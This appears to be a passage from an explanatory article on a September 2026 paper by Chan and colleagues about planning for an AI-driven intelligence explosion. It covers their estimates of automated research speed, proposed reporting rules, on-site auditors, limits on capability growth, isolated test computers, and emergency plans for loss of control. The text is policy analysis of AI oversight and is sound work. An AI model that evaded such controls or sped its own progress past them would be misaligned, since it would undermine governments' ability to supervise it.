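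Auditors could also work permanently at leading AI developers, as Chan and colleagues suggest. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. A permanent auditor can follow each model as the company builds it, so fast progress weakens this arrangement less than it weakens yearly visits. The auditor would still need methods that worked on the new model.

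### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues' paper is the most prominent attempt so far to plan for an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It appeared on 28 September 2026, the same day as Olson's (2026) report, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. According to the Greek news site Infocom, Clark, Pachocki and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

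They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. The definition doesn't require a vertical curve, a jump or a new kind of system, though they mention new paradigms among the advances that AI researchers might make. They focus on explosions that come from software alone.

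One estimate of the size of an automated workforce divides the roughly 10^13 tokens of text that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces in a researcher's working day. The result is 20 million automated researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost about as much to run as today's.

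They also calculate how much progress might speed up after full automation. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and with their average estimates each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

They have considerable doubts about these figures. The calculation requires the returns to research effort to stay above 1. The 90 percent credible intervals for the three areas of AI research they cite run from 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third rules out a gradual slowdown. The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from more chips. Experiments, scarce data, long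 training runs and tasks that AI can't do could all slow the process. The supply of text on the internet won't support even the current pace after 2028. They follow Cunningham and colleagues in judging that the feedback loop can't yet start an explosion but is probably getting close.

Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies should report. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the EU AI Act highlights automated AI research as a key concern, but that alone doesn't require companies to report on it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring figures on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI. Companies would also report how they supervise their internal systems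 and what has gone wrong. Most of these figures would still be meaningful if AI systems changed in kind, because they describe the company's research rather than the design of its models.

Chan and colleagues also propose ways to control the pace, including limits on how much capability may rise within a given period. Such a limit works best when progress is predictable. Suppose the limit is 10 points in six months, and a company trains a model that it expects to improve by 8 points but that improves by 25. The government can forbid the company to use the model, but the model already exists. Their proposal to require isolated computers for some tests and uses of AI systems that do research would be more valuable here, since it takes effect before anyone knows how capable the model is. They warn that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favourite.

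Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control over AI, and to practise them in war games. Governments would activate the plans as evidence emerged, because normal lawmaking would be too slow. But somebody has to decide when an explosion has begun, and Chan and colleagues say that defining this precisely is a problem for future work. A plan that takes effect when the pace of algorithmic progress doubles could work well in a steady acceleration but start too late for a jump. Other measures they propose, such as better medical defences against engineered viruses and legal limits on how governments use AI, don't need a trigger. They would be useful on any of these paths but can take years to put in place.
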